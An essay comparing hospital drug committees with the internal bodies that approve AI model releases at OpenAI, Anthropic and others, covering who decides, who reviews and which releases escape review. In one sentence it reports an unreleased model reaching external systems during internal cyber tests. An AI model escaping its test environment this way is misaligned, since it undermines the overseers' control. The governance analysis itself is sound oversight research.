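# Internal committees that approve and monitor AI model releases, judged by research on hospital drug committees

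## What review committees do, and why drug committees are a useful comparison

A review committee is a standing body inside an organisation that examines proposed uses or releases of something risky. It can approve a proposal, attach conditions, postpone it or refuse it, or advise someone who makes that decision. Hospitals have had such committees for drugs since the 1930s. Companies that build large AI models now have them for model releases, and so do some organisations that only use AI. It is hard to find out whether any of these committees makes a difference.

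Critics often call a committee a "rubber stamp", which strictly means that decisions would have been the same without it. The approval rate is a poor guide to whether this is true. If a committee approves every request for a year, its members may not be reading the papers. But staff may also know what the committee will ask and drop weak requests before filing them, or the approvals may come with limits that change what people do. A committee can also refuse a third of requests and change nothing, if the people it turns down go ahead by another route. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the committee, so anyone judging its effect has to infer it from evidence such as rewritten proposals, delayed releases and conditions that people obey.

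Gentamicin is an antibiotic that works against many kinds of bacteria, but heavy use breeds resistance. The drug committee at Bellevue Hospital in New York kept it available but required an infectious disease specialist to review each prescription and phone the pharmacy to authorise it. Use fell by about half, according to the National Association of Science Writers' *Bellevue Hospital*, an undated article by the journalist Carol Milano. The figure is rough because the article draws on interviews with people who ran the committee and the pharmacy, and it gives no comparison hospital. A count of the committee's approvals and refusals would have missed this drop because the drug stayed available.

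### Where drug committees came from

A formulary is the list of drugs that a hospital or insurer makes available, and the rules for their use. A pharmacy and therapeutics committee, or drug committee, manages it. *ASHP Guidelines on the Pharmacy and Therapeutics Committee and the Formulary System* (Ciccarello, Leber and colleagues, 2021) sets out how American hospital pharmacists think such a committee should run. The committee includes physicians, pharmacists, nurses and administrators, and it reports to the medical staff's leaders. Many companies that manage drug benefits for insurers have similar committees.

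Hospital drug committees were a response to the large number of drug products. In 1951 alone, 86 firms brought out 322 products, of which only 35 were distinct single chemicals, while 74 duplicated single chemicals and 211 were mixtures. Mordell and Himmelsbach quoted those numbers in *An Objective Approach to Drug Therapy* in 1953 to explain why a physician could no longer choose sensibly alone. They traced the organised response to Syracuse, New York, where the pharmacologist M. S. Dooley devised a plan in 1927 for physicians and pharmacists to select drugs together. The university hospital put it into practice in 1932. Milano credits Bellevue with the first formulary committee, in the mid-1930s, though the Syracuse dates look earlier.

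University Hospitals in Cleveland had more influence on what followed. Edward Spease, who directed pharmacy there, set up a pharmacy committee and a drug policy, which led to a formulary. A pharmacist and Catholic sister who trained under Spease recalled, in a lecture for the H. A. K. Whitney Lecture Award (1957), that the hospital stocked only three barbiturates and added no new drug without the committee's permission. According to Spease in *Background to Progress*, an official of the American College of Surgeons visited, talked to the physicians on the committee and asked for written standards, which the College then adopted. The older standard put the committee in charge of buying and issuing drugs. A revision around 1950 made the pharmacist responsible for that work and the committee responsible for developing a formulary, which Purdum (1950), in *Minimum Standards and the Future*, counted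 among the most important changes.

Drug committees became close to compulsory in American hospitals in 1965. The hospitals' accrediting body, now the Joint Commission, added an active drug committee to its requirements, and Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, made a formulary a condition of payment. Even then, according to Ciccarello and colleagues, formularies were typically no more than lists of what the pharmacy had in stock. Wider acceptance came only after studies in the 1980s described clinical and economic benefits. An inspector can easily confirm that a committee exists and meets, but hospitals evidently could meet that requirement for years without getting much from their committees.

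The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) still requires a hospital's medical staff to establish a formulary system, and the accreditation rules that took effect in January 2026 require a hospital to maintain a formulary, according to the Joint Commission's *Accreditation 360* (2025).

### One drug through the cycle

Suppose the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has just approved a new blood thinner, and a cardiologist at UCSF Health, a hospital system in San Francisco, wants to prescribe it. UCSF Health's *Pharmacy & Therapeutics Committee Charter* lets any clinician there request a drug, but not the manufacturer's representative. Ciccarello and colleagues add that the clinician should complete the application without the manufacturer's help and disclose any financial ties to the company. The request must arrive two weeks before the meeting, and the chair and secretary can decline to consider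 it, for instance because the clinical evidence is too thin.

The next step is the drug monograph, a written review of the evidence that a pharmacist usually prepares. It follows a standard format, and every statement needs either a reference or a label marking it as opinion. Manufacturers offer their own dossiers, but Ciccarello and colleagues advise "utmost caution" with them. Committee members have little time to go through the trials themselves, so the person who writes the monograph largely decides which comparisons they see.

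Committee members then discuss the drug at a meeting. The UCSF committee meets once a month, from 12:05 to 1:30 p.m., and gets through its whole agenda in that time. Schiff, Galanter and colleagues, who had chaired or sat on several American committees, described the discussions as often "subjective, unsystematic, and incomplete" in *A Prescription for Improving Drug Formulary Decision Making* (2012). They proposed a checklist of 48 questions on need, efficacy, safety, potential for misuse, cost and the decision process. The questions include whether the trials measured something patients care about, such as strokes, or only a laboratory value that stands in for it, and whether the committee should wait for studies still under way.

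The checklist also requires whoever proposes a drug to show evidence of some advantage, or the drug stays off the list. Schiff and colleagues concede that no committee will have the time or the data to answer all 48 questions. Their account of how meetings go is the judgement of experienced participants, which is weaker evidence than a measurement, but they have no obvious reason to disparage their own committees.

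The cardiologist who championed the blood thinner leaves before the committee deliberates and votes. UCSF's 15 voting members then have at least three days to vote electronically. A motion needs approval from only five of them, one third of the committee, and the result goes to the hospital's Executive Medical Board as a recommendation. Formal votes may matter less at other hospitals. Parrish (2018), a hospital pharmacist who has chaired several drug committees, writes in *Lecture 2—What Is a Formulary, Anyway?* that most such committees work by consensus.

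The committee often approves a drug with restrictions. It might reserve the blood thinner for cardiologists, for one diagnosis or for certain wards. Hospitals commonly confine drugs that paralyse the muscles to operating rooms and critical care, where staff can keep a patient breathing. Ciccarello and colleagues want the hospital to build such limits into its electronic ordering system, so that prescribers see them when choosing a drug. Prescribers can also use an exception process for patients whom no drug on the list will help, and the committee is supposed to monitor how often they do.

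A medication-use evaluation follows six to twelve months later. This is a planned check of how the hospital is using the drug and with what results. At UCSF, it compares actual use with the criteria the committee set, and actual costs with expected ones. Committees also periodically review whole classes of similar drugs and remove those that add nothing from the approved list. A serious new safety concern can trigger a faster review.

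Some committees plan the follow-up when they make the first decision. The committee at the Public Health Service clinic that Mordell and Himmelsbach described could accept a drug, deny it or grant a trial period. The clinic's surgeons wanted an oral muscle relaxant and tried a new one on selected patients. About a year later, they reported disappointing results and recommended against stocking it. A different drug did well in certain cases, and the committee agreed to stock it for those cases only.

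### The same steps for an AI model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a frontier safety framework, a set of rules that tie dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards and decisions. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, company leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The group can recommend release, more evaluation or stronger protections, as OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. According to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments, the board committee can also delay a major release until the company has dealt with safety concerns.

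| Step | A drug at a hospital | A model at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A clinician who wants to prescribe the drug applies | The company that built the model proposes to release it |
| Evidence | A pharmacist reviews trials that others ran | The company assesses the model's capabilities and safeguards, drawing on some outside experts |
| Discussion | Physicians, pharmacists, nurses and administrators weigh the drug against alternatives | The Safety Advisory Group considers whether safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm enough |
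| Decision | The committee votes and reports to the medical leadership | The group recommends, leadership decides, and a board committee can delay |
| Limits on use | Named prescribers, diagnoses or wards | Stronger protections as a condition of release |
| Follow-up | Planned evaluation after 6 to 12 months | Reassessment of safeguards |
| Removal | Class review or a safety concern leads to delisting | The company withdraws or replaces the model |

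The two columns are more similar than one might expect. At both UCSF and OpenAI, the committee only recommends, and a body above it makes the final decision, so advisory status alone can't be what makes a committee a rubber stamp. The columns differ in the first two rows. UCSF bars the manufacturer from submitting a request, while at an AI company only the manufacturer can submit one, and it also produces much of the evidence.

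OpenAI's rules are changing. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that by August the company was preparing another version. It also reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber tests.

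### Where the comparison breaks down

A hospital drug committee works for the buyer. If it turns down a new blood thinner, the hospital uses an older one and probably saves money, while the manufacturer bears the loss. An AI company's committee works for the maker, so when it refuses a release, its own employer loses revenue and perhaps its position against competitors. Financial pressure therefore makes refusing easier for a drug committee than for an AI committee. This seems to be the largest difference between them, and it means that refusals by drug committees offer only limited reassurance about AI committees.

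Drug buyers and drug makers have not always been separate, though. In the 1990s Merck, Eli Lilly and other manufacturers bought companies that manage drug benefits for insurers, and Parrish says they did it to shift market share towards their own brands. A drug committee inside one of those subsidiaries would have been judging its parent's products, roughly as an AI company's committee does now. Hospitals have milder conflicts of interest. Schiff and colleagues list the wish to please a clinician who brings in a lot of income among the biases to look for. An organisation that buys AI from someone else, such as a hospital choosing a diagnostic model, is in the usual position of a drug committee, judging a product it did not make.

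The second difference is that a formulary includes only drugs the FDA has already approved, so even a careless hospital committee adds a drug that has passed at least one serious review. An AI company's committee may be the only body that reviews a model before release. OpenAI's 2026 governance document lists legal requirements from California and the European Union that now bear on its safety practices, but neither makes a developer wait for a regulator to approve each model, as a drug company must for each drug. Early drug committees also had less regulation behind them. Bellevue set up its committee because it was worried about how little control there was over the production, safety and efficacy of drugs. In that respect the 1930s are a better match for AI than the present day, but studies of whether formularies do any good began to appear only decades later.

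Third, the tablet that a hospital evaluates after a year is chemically the same as the one its committee approved. AI companies update their models, connect them to new tools and replace them, sometimes within weeks, so an evaluation scheduled for six months after release may cover a product nobody uses any more. Drug committees have a smaller version of this problem, which they handle by sorting changes by size. A generic copy that the FDA deems equivalent needs no committee approval, while a biosimilar, a close but inexact copy of a biological drug, does. At UCSF, new formulations of a drug already on the list go through a consent agenda, where no discussion is expected. An AI committee needs a similar sorting rule, but it is much harder to write one for models, because a small change in training or in the tools a model can use may have large effects on what it does.

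### Which findings should carry over

A review committee has six working parts: the decisions that actually reach it (coverage), its members' freedom from a stake in the answer (independence), the evidence it sees, its power to refuse, its monitoring of what happens after approval, and the outside checks that can expose or correct it. The drug research applies better to some of these than to others.

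Findings about bias in drug committees should apply best to AI committees. A conflict of interest, meaning a financial, career or personal stake that could sway someone's judgement, affects reviewers in much the same way whether they are assessing a tablet or a language model. If anything, the worry is greater at an AI company, where the members of an internal committee are paid by the firm whose product they are judging. Findings about evidence should mostly apply too, at least those on who writes the summary, who carries the burden of proof and what a committee does when data are missing. So should findings about follow-up, because someone must be responsible for checking any product again against the original conditions.

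Findings about refusal are less reliable here, because a hospital loses little by refusing a drug. The timetables don't transfer at all. Relying on published trials and a regulator's file doesn't transfer either, because a new model has neither. Drug committees' lessons about saving money aren't relevant, because an AI release committee isn't trying to save money.

The drug research is patchy. Parrish wrote in 2018 that formulary decision-making was still not widely understood or much studied. Parrish's 1982 study of Ohio hospitals suggested that having a formulary helped them avoid ineffective drugs, but found no discernible effect from how the process was run.

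## How AI companies organise release decisions

A company's written rules show who is supposed to decide on a release, but not whether reviewers ever change the outcome. They can still reveal some weaknesses, such as reviewers who can only advise, or who were appointed by the person they advise. OpenAI, which relies on a committee, and Anthropic, which relies on a named officer, have both published enough to trace a decision from the first tests to the final approval.

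### Five design choices

*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists five choices a company has to make when it sets up a review body: what the body is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and what resources it gets. Its responsibilities could include overseeing model releases, helping with risk assessments or hearing from whistleblowers. It could be a group of employees or a separate organisation that the company can't easily dissolve.

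The drug committee at UCSF Health is responsible for the formulary, is part of the hospital system and votes on recommendations. A large part of its resources is the work of the pharmacists who prepare the evidence.

The paper came out in April 2023, five months before Anthropic adopted the first version of its release policy. It is a good checklist because it gives arguments for and against each option, but it has no data on how boards of different designs performed, so it is a poor guide to which designs work.

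### OpenAI's committee

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three areas of dangerous capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development.

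Staff begin with automated tests. OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold, and staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which might mean attacks by human experts or tests by an outside evaluator. The scores don't bind the group, because OpenAI wants it to judge all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. If the group concludes that a model is below the High threshold, it can recommend no further action, and nobody has to argue that the safeguards are good enough.

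If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the model could cause severe harm, match each one to a safeguard, present evidence of how well the safeguards work and estimate the remaining risk. "Severe harm" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The group then recommends release, more testing, better safeguards or a narrower release. It may ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence but doesn't have to.

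OpenAI requires the group to be confident before it recommends a release, which puts the burden of proof on the people who want to release the model. But OpenAI also wants any further demands to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Schiff and colleagues' checklist for drug committees sets the same burden of proof but doesn't include an instruction to limit disruption.

The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Appendix B of OpenAI's framework also lets leadership decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The group therefore can't stop a release by withholding or delaying its recommendation.

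OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a public summary, describes the group's members as internal safety leaders from different parts of the company. Leadership appoints them for renewable one-year terms. It also appoints the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Appendix B sets no quorum, voting rule or number of members, so in principle a chair could send up a recommendation that most members oppose. The short terms also let the chief executive drop a troublesome member within a year without dismissing anyone, and members can be aware of this even if it never happens.

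OpenAI documents the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for very sensitive material. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its findings in each area and its reasons for going ahead, with redactions where it thinks them necessary. It doesn't promise to publish the group's recommendation, so if the chief executive overruled the group, an employee could probably find out but an outsider might never know.

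The staff who prepare these reports matter as much as the group that reads them. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team the month before, but OpenAI disputes this.

### The board committee above it

OpenAI announced its board's Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Under Appendix B, the committee can examine the company's processes, review decisions and demand reports from leadership, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course of action.

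The committee has gained formal power since OpenAI wrote those rules. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure as a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose, under a nonprofit. The committee now belongs to the nonprofit's board. It can require safeguards and halt a release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that it formally requested a delay twice.

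The board committee is in a much stronger position than the Safety Advisory Group because it doesn't need the chief executive's agreement and its members don't owe their seats to the chief executive under Appendix B. But it may lack capacity. Not For Private Gain points out that its members are part-time directors and that there is no public evidence of staff dedicated to helping them oversee the company. This is weak evidence that no such staff exist, and OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing how many there are. A lack of staff would matter, since a hospital drug committee would clearly struggle without a pharmacist to write its monographs.

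The committee also gained relevant expertise in September 2026, when the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined it and the nonprofit's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Christiano also asked the world to judge companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Saying this publicly suggests that Christiano would be prepared to object, but one such member can't make up for a lack of staff or information.

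The written rules may not cover every body with a role. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote an open letter titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to those they regarded as responsible for safety oversight: the board committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a "Mission Advisory Council". Appendix B does not include that council in the decision chain.

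### OpenAI's second set of rules

In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under Californian and European law. It sets a much lower bar for harm than the Preparedness Framework, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It also covers a wider range of risks, including manipulation of the public and loss of control over a model.

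The new framework adds little about who decides, since OpenAI refers readers back to Appendix B for the details. It does name one more overseer for European purposes, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. It also commits OpenAI to justifying in writing any decision to accept a model's remaining risk, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification might stop being valid. Those conditions are useful because they give whoever monitors the model after release something specific to look for. The better drug committees similarly set the criteria for a follow-up when they approve a drug.

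Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a watered-down version of the old one. It objects that OpenAI no longer makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging capabilities and safeguards, and that the company now says only that it "may" seek outside testing. The objection about testing seems overstated, because the older framework also left the choice to OpenAI. The company promised to work with outside testers only if it decided that a deployment warranted it and if such testing was available and feasible.

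The objection about the group is stronger. The group still has a role because the Preparedness Framework still applies. But according to Not For Private Gain, the penalties OpenAI could face under California law are for failing to follow the new framework. That framework mentions the group's recommendations as an input to the written justification but leaves most of the group's duties in the Preparedness Framework, so those duties depend largely on OpenAI keeping its promise.

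OpenAI can also change both documents itself. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and leadership decides on them, as it does for releases. The group can propose changes to the legal framework, as can executives such as the head of preparedness and the general counsel, and the legal department runs the process. Material changes go to the board committee and the Irish board for oversight, and OpenAI has to publish them with reasons within 30 days.

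The Preparedness Framework is out of date. OpenAI promised to review it at least once a year, but in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found that the April 2025 version was still the latest. That version predates the restructuring, so it doesn't reflect the board committee's current powers. A more serious gap is that OpenAI hadn't worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need when it wrote the framework. It expected to update the document before any model reached that level, and committed to halting further development until it had specified the safeguards.

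On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model the company had placed at that level. OpenAI had said in August that it would revise the framework, and it described stronger safeguards for Astra, including isolated test environments and more monitoring. Not For Private Gain objects that the company was improvising these safeguards when they were already needed, which seems fair. The safeguards may well have been good, but without a prior standard, a reviewer would find it hard to justify calling them inadequate, especially when the model is finished and the company wants to release it.

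### Anthropic's officer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reviewing role to a designated member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, and has no equivalent of the Safety Advisory Group. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest on a page updated on 2 December.

The officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments. The officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it where it is unclear, checks major contracts against it, makes sure the work has enough resources and receives reports of violations.

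Anthropic's formal procedure centres on a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic has released, plus any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models did. A new release doesn't trigger a new report, but if the model is significantly more capable than those Anthropic has already analysed in public, the company publishes a separate analysis of it. This procedure resembles a drug committee's periodic review of a whole class of drugs, while OpenAI's is closer to a committee's handling of individual requests. A class review gives a better view of the overall risk, but Anthropic's policy gives much less detail about the steps that lead to any one release.

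Anthropic's experts assess the risks and write a draft report. Others in the company check it for weak methods, gaps and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then receive the report with the criticism, and decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for plans to develop or release models. After approving the report, they send it, their decisions and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

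At Anthropic, a director receives the criticism of a report along with the report itself and can compare them. This is a good idea, because drug committees often see only the finished monograph and have to trust that its author dealt with any objections.

But the directors normally see all this after the decision. The policy includes no waiting period and no procedure for the board or the Trust to reverse an ordinary approval. This may matter less than it seems, because a company's board can usually overrule its chief executive anyway, but a model is much harder to withdraw than to hold back. The policy also has no rule for disagreements between the chief executive and the officer, so it is unclear whether the officer can veto a release or only advise on it.

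The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report, in addition to the chief executive and the officer, if a marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is Anthropic's term for the argument that its models add little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, identifies this requirement as an additional oversight commitment for special cases.

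Anthropic's extra check on the argument that "everyone else is doing it" is sensible, since a company in a hurry would find that argument the most convenient. OpenAI allows a version of it too. It can lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that it rigorously confirms this, finds no meaningful increase in overall risk, admits the change publicly and stays more protective than the competitor. That decision goes through the usual chain, with no special approval from the board. OpenAI's conditions are tighter than Anthropic's, but Anthropic puts the argument before more people. Anthropic's arrangement has a loophole, though, because the policy doesn't assign the board or the Trust to judge whether the argument played a "major role". If that judgement falls to the chief executive and the officer, they decide whether they need anyone else's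 permission.

Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Anthropic also has to brief the Trust regularly. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy itself and must consult the Trust about them. At OpenAI, leadership decides on changes to the Preparedness Framework, though the board can reverse those decisions.

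Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports with redactions, which it must disclose and briefly justify. At least 200 employees receive the full text, far more people than any committee would have, and they can complain if the public version misleads. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance received the full text. Anthropic attributed the change to the sensitivity of some material and the company's growth. Staff can report violations anonymously, and if an anonymous report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, a board member must be among those who can receive it. About once a year, an outside organisation checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

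Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* describes how the company reviews models before using them internally. It also includes about two pages of review by Claude, Anthropic's own AI model. Claude may well catch mistakes that people miss, but it is hard to count its review as an independent check, because the assessment is largely about whether Anthropic's models can be trusted.

### The two chains side by side

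"Not stated" in this table means that the company's published rules leave the point open.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the case | Staff, in a Capabilities Report and, if the model crosses a threshold, a Safeguards Report | Staff experts, in a Risk Report every 3 to 6 months |
| Who reviews it | The Safety Advisory Group | Internal critics, usually some outsiders, and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
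| Who decides | The chief executive or a designated person | The chief executive and the officer; also the board and the Trust if the case relies heavily on marginal risk |
| How reviewers settle disagreements | The group's chair decides | Not stated |
| Who can reverse the decision | The board; its safety committee can halt a release | Not stated for ordinary approvals |
| Who appoints the reviewers | Company leadership | Not stated for the officer |
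| Number of reviewers | Not stated | One officer; number of internal critics not stated |
| What the public sees | Test findings and reasons for release | Redacted Risk Reports, with analyses of some individual models |
| What the company doesn't promise to publish | The group's recommendation | The internal feedback |

### A named officer or a committee

On paper, Anthropic's single officer is a stronger check than OpenAI's committee, because the officer takes part in the release decision while the committee only advises the person who makes it. In Schuett and colleagues' terms, the two companies made different choices about whether the reviewer's decision is binding, and that probably matters more than the number of reviewers.

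The difference in how many people decide is also smaller than it looks. The chair of OpenAI's group makes its final decision, so the arrangement looks rather like one officer with several advisers. On a drug committee like UCSF's, by contrast, members vote and can outvote the chair.

When a named officer approves a release, everyone knows whom to blame if it goes badly, which gives the officer a reason to read the report carefully. But nobody is an expert on viruses, hacking and the behaviour of AI models all at once, so the officer depends heavily on the people who drafted the assessment. A committee can include someone who knows the subject and can ask the drafters awkward questions. Anthropic partly makes up for the officer's limited expertise by collecting internal criticism, but the critics don't have a vote.

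At Anthropic, a single officer proposes, interprets and applies the rules, and oversees whether the company follows them. The revised hospital standard of around 1950 divided a similar set of jobs between the pharmacist and the drug committee. Anthropic has separated some of these jobs, since the board approves changes to the policy and outsiders check the procedures, but the officer still interprets the rules day to day.

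That interpretation has become more important since Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to specific safeguards at each capability threshold, whatever its competitors did, so an officer could check whether any were missing. Anthropic now publishes recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone, and separate plans of its own. Each Risk Report has to explain whether the benefits of the company's models justify their risks. This may be a more honest description of the decision, because the old lists could be both too rigid and out of date. But it also makes it much harder for an employee to say no, because the chief executive can dispute an opinion about risks and benefits more easily than the fact that a safeguard is missing.

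Both chains depend heavily on the chief executive. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay at the end of November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. This is good evidence that the company can stop when its chief executive wants to, but it doesn't show what would happen if the officer wanted to stop and the chief executive didn't.

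Companies could combine the two designs. A committee would examine the case and record its disagreements, and an officer outside the release team would then have to sign before the model is released. OpenAI could adopt most of this arrangement by changing the line in Appendix B that lets leadership decide without the group.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

In February 2025, three other large developers published new or updated frameworks that also left release decisions to people inside the company. Of these, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* came closest to using committees. If a model reached a capability threshold, a corporate governance body had to judge its safety case adequate before general release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The company named several internal councils that could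 approve its response to a dangerous capability, including an AGI Safety Council, but did not specify which would handle a given model.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has the same title as OpenAI's later document, gave the final decision to executive officers or their delegates. They received the test results and a recommendation, which had to include an argument that the model's benefits outweighed its remaining risks. In Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, a leadership team could approve a model, ask for more testing or require further safeguards.

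Requiring a council to find the safety case adequate before release is a stronger design than having a group that can only recommend, provided the council's members are free to find it inadequate. OpenAI's arrangement is closer to executives approving a recommendation from their own staff. In Schuett and colleagues' terms, all three companies said something about responsibilities and who decides, but the February 2025 texts contained much less about membership and resources. Those details would show whether the reviewers have the time, expertise and freedom to disagree.

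## Which releases reach the committee and which go around it

A committee has no influence over a release that nobody sends to it, so the organisation needs rules about which releases require review. Staff have to apply these rules before the committee knows a release exists. If they wrongly decide not to send one, the mistake is easy to miss because the release doesn't appear in the committee's minutes.

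### Drugs that aren't on the list

Ciccarello and colleagues want a hospital's drug committee to review every medication in use, including herbal remedies, blood products and the contrast agents that patients receive before some scans. Generic copies are exempt from committee approval but still need a quick check for names that staff might confuse with another drug's. When the gap between a drug's effective dose and a harmful one is narrow, experts or the committee should consider looking at the evidence before the pharmacy switches to a generic.

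Typical reasons for an exception are that the patient is allergic to the listed drug, has tried it without success, or has a condition that no listed drug treats. If the committee has decided that an expensive drug has little or no role at the hospital, a prescriber may need the medical director's approval to use it.

The guideline also recommends that hospitals collect information on exceptions so that the committee can look for trends. Forty requests for the same drug, unlike one, suggest either that the list is wrong or that prescribers have found a convenient way around it.

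During a drug shortage, hospital staff may have to substitute another drug before the committee can meet. Ciccarello and colleagues accept this, but they want a shortage update on the committee's regular agenda so that members hear about every such change. An AI company that has to alter a model urgently, for instance to block an attack, could likewise make the change first and then report it at a regular committee meeting.

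### An exceptions committee in Israel

In *Factors affecting decisions of an HMO Drug Exemptions Committee* (2024), Topol, Weiss and colleagues studied a committee that handles only exceptions. It decides whether Maccabi Healthcare Services, an Israeli insurer and care provider with about 2.7 million members, will pay for drugs outside the national formulary. The committee's 12 members, who have one vote each, are six physicians, three pharmacists, a social worker, a legal adviser and a budget adviser.

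The researchers examined requests from adults that the committee decided on between June 2017 and December 2018. They excluded drugs for cancer and blood diseases, which made up 60% of all requests, because the government reserves much of its annual funding for new drugs for them. That left 335 requests with usable records. They followed the patients for a median of 33 months.

The committee approved 282 of the 335 requests, or 84%, and nearly all its decisions were unanimous. But it was much stricter with expensive requests. Maccabi's management had set a limit on the cost of treating every similar patient for a year. The committee approved 251 of the 259 requests below that limit (97%) and only 31 of the 76 above it (41%).

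Topol and colleagues also estimated the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Exceeding the cost limit cut the odds of approval by about 99%, and the availability of another suitable treatment cut them by about 80%. A rare disease multiplied the odds by seven. Moderate or strong evidence multiplied the odds by about 41, but the plausible range is wide, from 7 to 237, because only 20 requests relied on weak evidence.

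The committee's decisions look worse when judged by patients' outcomes. The researchers counted an approval as a success if the patient clearly benefited from the drug, and a refusal as a success if the patient did well without the drug or obtained it privately and didn't benefit. By this standard, 76% of approvals succeeded, but only 47% of refusals did. The other 28 of the 53 patients whom the committee turned down either got worse or benefited from the drug after getting it with private insurance. High cost was the only factor the researchers could link to unsuccessful decisions.

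The study is fairly weak evidence about the quality of the decisions. Some patients who improved on a drug would have improved anyway, and two of the researchers judged the outcomes of a committee they describe as their own. The study is better evidence that a committee can approve most requests and still affect what happens, though perhaps not always for the better. It can't show how many physicians never applied because they expected a refusal or didn't know they could apply.

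### What counts as a new case

An AI company could send a model to review after any of five events. Each definition has a gap.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | The first release of a more capable system | A new version that the company treats as the old model |
| A material update | Further training or new tools that raise the risk | Many small changes that add up |
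| A new use | A move from drafting letters to giving medical advice, for example | Uses that customers invent for themselves |
| Wider access | A step from a few testers to the general public | A partner's trial with its own customers |
| Internal deployment | Employees using a model for their work | Experiments that the company classes as research |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework combines several of these. It covers any "new or updated deployment" with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks. CyberScoop quoted this wording in an article about security researchers' concerns over GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

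The rule is sensible, but staff must judge what a model might be able to do before the full review that would measure it. OpenAI's automated tests help if staff run them on every candidate. The rule also lets OpenAI use an older model's report for a new model, much as the maker of a generic drug relies on the original's approval, except that OpenAI itself decides whether the old report is good enough.

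The same article cites a narrower rule from a 2023 OpenAI post on governance, in which the company said it would prioritise safety testing only for models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier. Under this rule, a model that once needed testing no longer does once competitors' models overtake it, even though it is just as dangerous as before. A model can also be weaker than its rivals overall and still be easier to misuse.

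OpenAI's second set of rules, the Frontier Governance Framework, applies to models based on how much computing power was used to train them, because the laws behind it set thresholds that way. The Preparedness Framework doesn't use these thresholds. An outsider can check a computing threshold more easily than a judgement about danger, but the threshold is a crude measure because better training methods can make a smaller model more capable than an older, larger one.

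The second framework has a better rule for updates. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise a model's safety report if further training changes its capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. These triggers depend on what has changed, so the company can't avoid them by keeping the same model name. For its most capable models, OpenAI must also consider at least every six months whether the report needs updating.

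### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor at the time, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. The public later learned of several disputes about what that board had seen or approved. Much of the evidence comes from people who had fallen out with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but their accounts are specific enough to be useful.

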